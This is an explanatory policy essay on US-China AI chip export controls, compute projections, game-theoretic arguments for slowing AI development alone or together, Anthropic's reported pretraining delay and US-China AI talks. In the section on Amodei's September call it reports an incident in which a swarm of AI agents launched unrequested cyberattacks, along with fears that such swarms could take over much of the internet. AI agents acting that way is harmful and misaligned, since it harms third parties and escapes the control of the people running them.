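Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's explanation, puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large job among small sites. Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days.

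Satellites can't reliably spot a site with only 760 chips, so the rule relies on exporters and data centre operators to identify their customers and those customers' owners, which some will have little desire to do.

Renting does have one advantage for the United States, because an operator can cut off a tenant the same day, while a chip that China has bought keeps working for years whatever Washington later decides. If American companies own the data centre, the government could let Chinese firms use a lot of compute and still be able to take it away. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) instead describes the rule's aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

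### What China can make for itself

China can buy or rent foreign chips, which keeps its AI developers close to the frontier now but leaves them vulnerable to changes in American export policy. It can also forgo foreign chips, which gives domestic chipmakers the customers, revenue and experience they need to catch up later. For years it bought foreign technology while trying to build its own industry. Its government announced in 2014 that it wanted a world-leading industry at every step of the supply chain by 2030, and American exports of chipmaking equipment to China then rose from $1.4 billion a year to $6.8 billion in 2021.

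China has since moved towards building alone. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that after the United States approved the H200 and MI308 for export to China, Beijing encouraged companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary". It also cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will make up 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026.

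Other figures point the same way but differ on the amount. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, expects Huawei's Ascend chips alone to have about 60% of the market by the end of 2026, which is more than TrendForce's figure for all Chinese companies over the year. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, but ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that the company admits Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that would leave foreign suppliers about 10%.

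Domestic market share is a poor guide to domestic output, because it rises when foreign chips become unavailable. If China buys 25 domestic chips and 75 foreign ones, and the foreign supply then falls to 25, the domestic share doubles to 50% with no extra domestic chips. Sales figures are better evidence. Biren, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, up nearly 2,000%, but that growth rate implies a starting point of only about $9 million.

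The chips are also much weaker than the best American ones. By Hart's rough estimates, the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60% to 70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and does about one-seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300 in a low-precision format that suits modern AI. A Chinese developer would need about seven 910Cs to match one B300, and more in practice, because connecting extra chips wastes time and power. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (September 2026) described Huawei's goal as making Ascend chips able to run every AI model, so Huawei cares about compatibility as well as speed.

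Memory is another weakness. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, even though the industry is having a record year with simpler memory. Huawei ships its own HBM without saying who makes it, so it is hard to know how much of its chip output it could maintain if foreign memory supplies stopped.

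Smuggling is even harder to measure because it goes unreported. The November rule's list of five high-risk countries shows where American officials think chips are being diverted. A few days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department also restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and to six other organisations in Southeast Asia. These measures show that officials take smuggling seriously, but not how many chips have reached China.

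### Why the United States can't withhold chips alone

Companies outside the United States make the most advanced lithography machines, fabricate most AI processors and produce most of the high-bandwidth memory. Suppose China buys 100 machines of some type each year, 30 of them from American firms. If those firms have to stop selling and allied competitors replace 25 of the 30, China loses 5 machines while American firms lose 30 sales. Each allied government is tempted to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains most by selling while the others hold back.

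A step in chip production is easier to control when it has a single supplier. If the Dutch government refuses to let ASML's most advanced machines go to China, no other company can supply them. But relying on that refusal also gives the Netherlands a veto over American strategy. Controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) similarly requires South Korea's cooperation, and controlling fabrication requires Taiwan's.

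The United States has both negotiated with allies and compelled them. It reached agreements with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with its own. It also claims authority over goods made abroad if their makers use American technology, software or equipment. It applied this foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei in 2020 and extended it to memory and chipmaking equipment in 2024, which brought South Korean firms with factories in China under the rule. In September 2025, the Bureau announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants would lose their standing permission to receive American equipment at the end of the year. Downing counts these plants among the sources of China's memory output, so the policy hurts South Korea more than it hurts most allies.

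In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, a Global Public Policy Institute assessment of Sullivan's strategy, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) argue that the United States would do best to win its allies' voluntary support. Compulsion works quickly, but it gives foreign companies a reason to replace the American parts that put them under American law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for pressing allies to match American controls and not to "backfill", or sell what American firms no longer can. Feith says this has yet to happen. The November 2026 rule adds threats of import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

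China can restrict exports too. In July 2025, the Bureau lifted licence requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Since slowing a rival invites this kind of response, a government has to consider both what its first move would achieve and which side would suffer more from a series of such moves.

### The choices side by side

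In this table, a China that "buys" while the United States withholds has to rely on smuggled and rented chips:

| | China buys | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US sells** | Now: American firms earn revenue and Chinese developers keep pace. Later: the gap is smaller, but China still depends on American supply. | Now: American firms sell little and Chinese developers are short of compute by choice. Later: China has its own supply and the US has lost its leverage. |
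| **US withholds** | Now: China gets only what it can smuggle or rent. Later: it has neither a secure supply nor a strong industry. | Now: the gap is widest. Later: the gap depends on how well Chinese factories do, and American firms have lost the market. |

If China expects the United States to withhold chips, it does better to build its own than to depend on smugglers. The United States, in turn, has little future revenue or leverage to protect by selling if it expects China to build regardless. Withholding and building therefore reinforce each other. An arrangement in which the United States sells and China buys can also last, but only if China trusts the supply and the United States values revenue and leverage more than a larger lead.

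A simple example shows how much trust China needs. Suppose foreign chips give it 10 units of compute now. Later they give it 10 if the United States still sells and 2 if it has stopped. If China builds, it gets 4 now and 8 later. The better choice depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much the later period matters:

| Weight of the later period compared with now | China should build if the chance of a cut-off is above |
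|---|---|
| Equal | No chance is high enough |
| Twice as much | 62.5% |
| Five times as much | 40% |

A government should buy whatever chips it can get if it expects the next two years to decide the AI race, and build its own if it expects the contest to last decades and doesn't trust its supplier. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, which suggests that it expects a long contest, a cut-off or both. Washington blocked sales of the H20 and reversed the decision a few months later. That can only have raised Beijing's estimate of the chance of a cut-off, so the later offer of the H200 was worth less to Beijing than the chip's speed suggests.

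The American decision also depends on timing. If the decisive moment is close, the United States gains by withholding chips now and has little reason to worry about a Chinese industry that matures in the 2030s. If it is far away, lost revenue and leverage matter more. If both governments expect a short race, the United States would therefore want to keep the same chips that China wants to get.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

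*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, tries to quantify the American options. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, whether owned or rented. In its transactional scenario, the United States lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

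The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have, with China's compute as a share of America's in brackets:

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

Strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40% less compute in 2027 than the transactional policy would, if American compute is the same in both scenarios. Rhodium describes this as a doubling of the gap between the United States and China, from 6 times to 12. If China's compute doubles every year, however, the country would need 2.6 years to reach the current American level from a sixfold gap and 3.6 years from a twelvefold one, so doubling the gap gains the United States only one year.

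By 2030, Chinese production affects China's share of compute as much as American policy does. Access to American compute adds 13 or 14 percentage points, whether China's domestic production grows quickly or slowly, and fast domestic growth adds the same amount. One argument against controls is that they defeat themselves by pushing China to build its own chips. Even if strict controls cause fast growth and the transactional policy causes slow growth, the United States has 5 times as much compute as China in 2030 either way, after a larger lead in 2027. For controls to have reduced the American lead by 2030, they would have to more than triple the compute that China gets from its own chips.

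These are one firm's projections, rounded to whole numbers, and small changes in them could change the conclusion. They also end in 2030. A Chinese industry that has grown quickly by then would probably keep growing, and the United States could no longer cut off China's chip supply. People who oppose controls for this reason are making a claim about the 2030s, which the scenarios don't test.

Rhodium ties the dispute to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the United States has a short period in which its compute lead could decide who reaches it first. They argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, who headed Nvidia until November 2026, and others expect a more gradual process in which tight controls would speed up China's self-reliance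 and waste the chance to keep it dependent.

According to Rhodium, each side tends to underestimate what it gives up. Beijing does without better chips, supporters of controls do without Chinese revenue, and opponents accept a smaller lead. Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. On that path, China continues to build while the United States gets neither dependable leverage nor the largest possible lead. Either policy would also require the United States to stop chip smuggling and unregulated renting of compute, since China won't pay for authorized access to compute it can get without authorization.

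### Do controls slow China down or speed up its self-reliance?

Controls could leave China with less compute now and more domestic production later. The evidence for the immediate loss is fairly strong. Chinese companies rent compute abroad and buy smuggled chips, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful as foreign ones. The known weaknesses of the Ascend 910C and the shortage of Chinese HBM also suggest that China has lost compute.

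The case that controls speed up self-reliance is strongest on the demand side. The Asia Society says the controls accelerated domestic investment and workarounds, and Hart reports that Chinese technology giants redirected their orders to domestic chips after controls tightened. But the 2014 plan came well before the controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. CSIS says Chinese buyers of older, simpler chips are switching to domestic suppliers because they fear future controls, their government pushes them to switch, and the domestic products have become more competitive. Of these reasons, only the fear of future controls is a direct effect of American policy.

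China's reluctance to buy the H200 counts against the hope that renewed sales would restore its dependence. Opponents of controls can reply that China had already learned not to rely on American supply. Both explanations fit the facts, and we can't observe what China would have done without controls. Either way, selling more chips now is unlikely to bring back the relationship of 2014.

More customers don't automatically enable a chipmaker to make better chips. That takes equipment, materials and experience, and export controls directly restrict the supply of equipment. American equipment exports to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was still three times that of 2014, and it excludes sales through other countries. The Congressional Research Service also describes large gaps in the controls. As of September 2025, CXMT, the company leading China's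 work on HBM, was still free to buy American chipmaking equipment, and some Chinese firms faced accusations of passing restricted equipment to SMIC, China's leading chip fabricator.

CXMT's case suggests that controls only partly explain China's difficulties. The company could buy American tools, yet a year later no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours tight controls, accepts that memory and packaging are difficult physical problems on which the United States has limited direct leverage, but argues that Congress can do more about the fabrication of logic chips. The chairmen of two House committees have also asked for tighter limits on equipment. Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* notes that they did so as China appeared to be making breakthroughs that Washington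 had long tried to prevent.

The strength of the self-reliance argument therefore depends on what the United States withholds. If it sells chips but blocks equipment, Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers and fewer ways to improve. They get a protected market and the means to supply it if the United States instead blocks chips but allows equipment sales, and American policy has at times come close to this. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the gap is 17 times without growth in Chinese production and 5 times with it, so equipment controls that slowed this growth could matter as much as any decision about the H200.

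### Has the lead been spent on safety?

A frontrunner can use part of its lead for testing, but officials have given other reasons for the controls. Sullivan cited military strength and economic leadership, and officials cited weapons, surveillance and human rights in the October 2022 announcement. None of them mentioned extra time to make American systems safer. In the May 2025 announcement, officials promised to "maintain global AI dominance". The administration gave up part of the lead in return for revenue when it approved H200 exports.

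The controls may still reduce some dangers even if the United States doesn't slow down. The November rule is meant to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services from using American compute for weapons and cyberattacks. A chip shortage also affects Chinese developers like a steep rise in the price of compute. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, such a rise makes the outcome safer only if safety falls behind as systems grow. A developer that is behind and has less compute might instead do less testing to keep up.

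A lead in compute is also less useful for safety than its size suggests. FDD Action estimates that Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide was about 1% in 2025 and 30% in 2026, so a large compute gap has not stopped their rapid spread. The national lead also doesn't belong to any single American company. If the United States had 12 times as much compute as China and five American developers shared it equally, each would have 2.4 times as much as all of China, but none would have a lead over the other four that gave it time for tests.

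## AI developers and governments deciding whether to slow down alone or together

An AI developer can promise to be careful whatever its rivals do, or it can make its promise depend on what they do. OpenAI made its promise conditional in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

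Such a clause makes sense if the first careless system creates most of the danger, as in the RAND model, where a second racer adds none. The other developers would then lose customers by taking extra care, without making anyone safer. But if every careless system adds its own danger, the clause increases the total danger.

A matching clause can also discourage carelessness, because a company that drops its safeguards can expect others to follow before long. But this means one lapse, or one misunderstanding, can spread. If four companies each have a 10% chance per year of cutting their safeguards or appearing to, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. Every company with such a clause may then relax its own safeguards, which it would have kept under an unconditional promise.

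An unconditional promise of restraint may hand the lead to a worse developer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, gave this as the reason Anthropic won't stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, and only a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. If joint restraint would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic should stop only when it is more than 57% sure that the others will follow. OpenAI may well make the same estimate in its own favor, in which case both companies race, each believing it is protecting the world. The same trap appears in Tan's model when each side thinks it is the safer developer.

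### From the July letter to the November delay

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of competing AI developers jointly warned that AI progress may accelerate beyond human control once AI can automate AI research, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

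Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and more joined later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge is valuable in a coordination game, but signing requires little sacrifice, so it should raise a rival's trust only slightly.

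On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minor, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

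Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities and they spent that time on alignment.

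His plan has three steps, and each depends on more people than the one before:

- A developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

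Only the second and third steps would slow development, so Anthropic's unconditional promise in September covered openness but not speed. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites an earlier company statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes also doubts that Amodei's measures would address the danger Amodei describes.

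*The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed Amodei's call, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was suspicious of Amodei because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also did not want the industry to police itself. A common speed limit does make the leader harder to overtake. Altman and Musk's support is therefore some evidence that they take the danger seriously, although it committed them to nothing.

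Anthropic slowed part of its own work on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. No particular incident prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

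Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve capabilities to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, writes that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

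Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, its shares rose 15.9%, according to ABC News. One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay itself, but the rise gives no sign that they considered it a serious loss.

### How much time the delay gains

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six weeks put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

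The delay sets Anthropic back only slightly because the company has postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn until then. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it six weeks late would set the company back about two and a half days.

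Amodei and Lifland are measuring different effects of a delay. Anthropic can lose customers by selling a better product six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. The company therefore sacrifices more than everyone else gains in extra time.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, provided that Anthropic keeps it up. A postponed training run delays one model once, whereas a waiting period applies again to each new model before it can help build the next, so the delays add up. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's median estimates for the two periods are:

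| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. If small improvements were exempt, a company could divide a large advance into steps that each seem too small to count.

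The November delay could have a greater effect if it persuaded rivals to slow down too, as a convincing commitment does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The delay has to be a real sacrifice to convince them. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a trick.

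Embedded evaluators could check this by comparing the company's training plans from before and after the decision. One such evaluator, METR, has already produced similar information by reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate gives a rival reason to welcome a delay, but also to doubt that Anthropic has become slow.

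### Setting an example

Amodei's other argument for acting alone, which he calls the "race to the top", depends on recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

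If he is right, restraint helps a company recruit, a benefit that most of the models leave out. Suppose a company loses 2 units of value from the delay if it adopts a safeguard, and 3 from lost recruits if it doesn't. It then adopts the safeguard even if its rivals don't. This works best for practices that slow a company only a little, such as publishing a risk report. A long delay in releasing a model sets the company back much more, and talented engineers may prefer to join the company that is ahead.

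Amodei admits that the leader has the most influence and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the influence is not worth the acceleration. He says Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices because they expect the company to like it.

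### What an agreement among developers would need

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) sets out what developers would have to settle to slow down together. Anton Leicht says they first need a standard, which could limit model capabilities, the computing power they spend on research, or the share of their resources that goes to new systems instead of existing ones. They then need a way to check compliance, and finally the government's support. As of mid-September, he had seen little substantive response to Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry.

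Leicht also warns that if one major developer refuses to join, the world faces almost as much risk as before. This is close to the RAND assumption, and it makes a voluntary agreement fragile. If five developers each independently had a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all five would join is only 59%.

Competition law makes an agreement even harder. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had written in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Leicht mentions that the president could also use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

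The legal danger gives developers a reason to act separately. However, a company that postpones its own model without an agreement with its rivals has no assurance that they will do the same. Closer coordination would give the companies more assurance, but it would also more closely resemble what the subscribers object to.

If a law set the same limits for every developer, the companies would not have to agree among themselves. Amodei's November proposal would require the waiting period, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving the government this power but would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether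 a model is safe enough, so each decision to block one could be disputed. A regulator can at least count chips, although a cap on them would also restrict harmless research.

Leicht considered neither route likely in September, because President Trump had shown no interest and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

### How far an American lead would stretch

Even if every American developer slowed down, Chinese developers might not. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This lead limits how much time the United States can gain by slowing down without China, however sharply it slows down.

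Suppose the lead is nine months. If the United States stops completely and China continues at full speed, China catches up after nine months. If the United States continues at half speed, China needs 18 months, but in that time American developers make nine months of progress. They have again gained nine months for safety work. At 90% of full speed, the lead lasts seven and a half years and still provides only nine extra months. To gain more, the United States has to slow China down too. The next table assumes that American developers go at half speed:

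| China's speed | Time until China catches up | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 9 months |
| 70% of full speed | 45 months | 22.5 months |
| Half speed | Never | No limit |

The first row may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers probably couldn't maintain full speed alone if they depend on copying American models. If they could steal the newest models, the row would be too optimistic.

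People who want to slow down disagree largely because they differ on how much extra time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference. A lead of 6 to 12 months doesn't quite provide this, but it could if export controls also slowed China. So he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that he supports three bills to restrain China (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and believes the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. Amodei still rejects a full stop, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

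Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In the table, that is possible only if China moves about as slowly as the United States, so he wants an international agreement. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing for six months of failed talks would cut the US lead from nine months to three, and China would know this and might stall.

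The Trump administration values its lead over China too highly to give it up by slowing down. Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

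In the RAND model, this means a large reward for coming first and a small downside to racing, so Washington's best choice is to race whatever China does. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if Washington would prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and in a deadlock if it would not. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty that China could not evade would appeal to Washington. Trump's opposition to global rules for AI, which he repeated in November, suggests a deadlock.

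Bessent's argument is strongest for dangers that come from China, such as cyberattacks that use Chinese models. But a lead over China offers no protection when an American system gets out of control, as in the incident that alarmed Amodei.

### What China would accept

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the September call as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, writing with Leicht, attributes this partly to Beijing's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. He doesn't expect the position to be permanent, because it may change when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

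The suspicion of containment has some basis in the proposals. If both countries moved at the same reduced speed, China would stay 6 to 12 months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If the United States also kept its export controls, China would probably fall further behind. A Chinese official could regard Amodei's combination of safety talks and export controls as a proposal under which China would gradually lose.

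Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from this objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China and use the threat to obtain a mutual deal. In the exchange their subtitle describes, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, the United States would give up this pressure in return for Chinese restraint.

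Illustrative payoffs for China show why the plan needs both the threat and the fair terms:

| Outcome | China's payoff |
|---|---|
| China races and the US does not throttle it | 3 |
| Both slow down on equal terms | 2 |
| China races while the US throttles it | 1 |
| China accepts permanent second place | 0 |

Without the threat, China prefers racing even to a fair deal (3 versus 2). With the threat, China prefers a fair deal to racing under pressure (2 versus 1), but it still prefers racing to a deal that keeps it second (1 versus 0).

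The threat also has to be conditional. If China expects the United States to hold it back no matter what it signs, the fair deal is no longer available, and China races. American policy could easily give that impression. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the November chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The United States can still offer to lift such a rule in return for concessions, but the offer will work only if Beijing believes that a later administration or Congress would honor it.

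Throttling must also hurt China enough for the threat to work. If Chinese factories could soon supply most of the chips China needs, racing under pressure might be worth 2.5 to China instead of 1, and the threat would fail. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the threat is powerful now but will weaken over time, which is a reason to negotiate early.

China has vowed to retaliate against new curbs, and its rare-earth exports remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. An AI agreement could work the same way, with each side giving up a little and checking that the other had done the same before the next step. Neither side would risk much by going first, but the process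 would take time, which is a problem if AI progress is accelerating.

Lifland's and Salib's proposals suit different games. If China already prefers joint restraint and only doubts American intentions, the two countries are in a coordination game. The American pause that Lifland proposes would then be enough because it would give China evidence of restraint, while Salib's threat could confirm China's doubts. If China would rather race while the United States holds back, a pause would only give it a chance to pull ahead, and Salib's threat is the better tool because it changes the payoffs.

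### What Trump and Xi have agreed on AI

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, whose next meeting was due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

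According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Analysts told Reuters that the year's summits had produced few concrete results for the United States, and they expected little more from the next meeting, due in Miami in mid-December.

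None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In practice, both governments have adopted a third position, cooperating on safety without slowing down. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". This position assumes that some dangers hurt both countries and that reducing them gives neither an advantage. An incident channel could reduce one such danger. If a swarm of American AI agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war.

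Cooperation of this kind is easier to reach than a slowdown because neither side has to give up its place in the race. But it could make racing slightly more attractive. In the RAND model, a smaller danger of war makes racing less harmful, which can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would still be better off in the safer race, but they would find it harder to agree to stop. A telephone line is unlikely to reduce the harm that much. It may do more to build trust, since officials who handle small incidents honestly will have some evidence about each other when they discuss larger commitments.

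### Whether China is running the same race

China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching superintelligence first, which all these arguments assume is its goal. In August 2025, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China's reluctance to buy the H200, which Bessent described as a "paucity of orders", also suggests that it isn't racing.

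However, Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to worry Washington, and a company may pursue AGI whatever its government prefers. Beijing's rejection of a slowdown is consistent with seeking either AGI or practical uses of AI. A country that wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals still benefits from better models, and may suspect that talk of catastrophe is an excuse to withhold them. Rendall and colleagues warn that American behaviour may also determine which aim China pursues.

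The answer affects how much the United States risks by slowing down. A country that puts adoption first loses little by coming second, because it can still use models that arrive a few months late. If China is such a country, it would need less persuasion to hold back, like the laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and Salib's threat might be unnecessary. But China would also have less to fear from staying outside an agreement, as long as it could keep using what others had built.

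Even if China's government is content to follow while it is nine months behind, it may become more ambitious if an American slowdown brings it level. The United States could test this with a limited slowdown. If American developers went at 80% of full speed for six months, they would lose only about five weeks of their lead even if China continued at full speed. Chinese developers would narrow the gap in that time whatever their government wanted, so a smaller gap would be weak evidence of a change in its aims. A sudden rise in orders for foreign chips, or a shift of computing power from serving customers to training new models, would be a clearer sign that Beijing had decided to race.

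## Companies adopting AI: early, late or with their competitors

China's "AI Plus" targets depend on companies deciding to use AI. An insurer deciding whether to let AI handle its claims faces a smaller version of the choice AI developers face.

Suppose two insurers earn 10 each. Adopting AI costs 2, and an insurer that adopts alone takes 5 from its rival, so it earns 13 and the rival earns 5. If both adopt, neither gains customers and each earns 8. Each insurer therefore earns 3 more by adopting than by waiting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both adopt and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had adopted.

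Now suppose a hurried system has a 20% chance of a failure that costs 20, which is an expected loss of 4. The outcome depends on who bears it:

| Who bears the loss | Both wait | Adopt alone | Wait alone | Both adopt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
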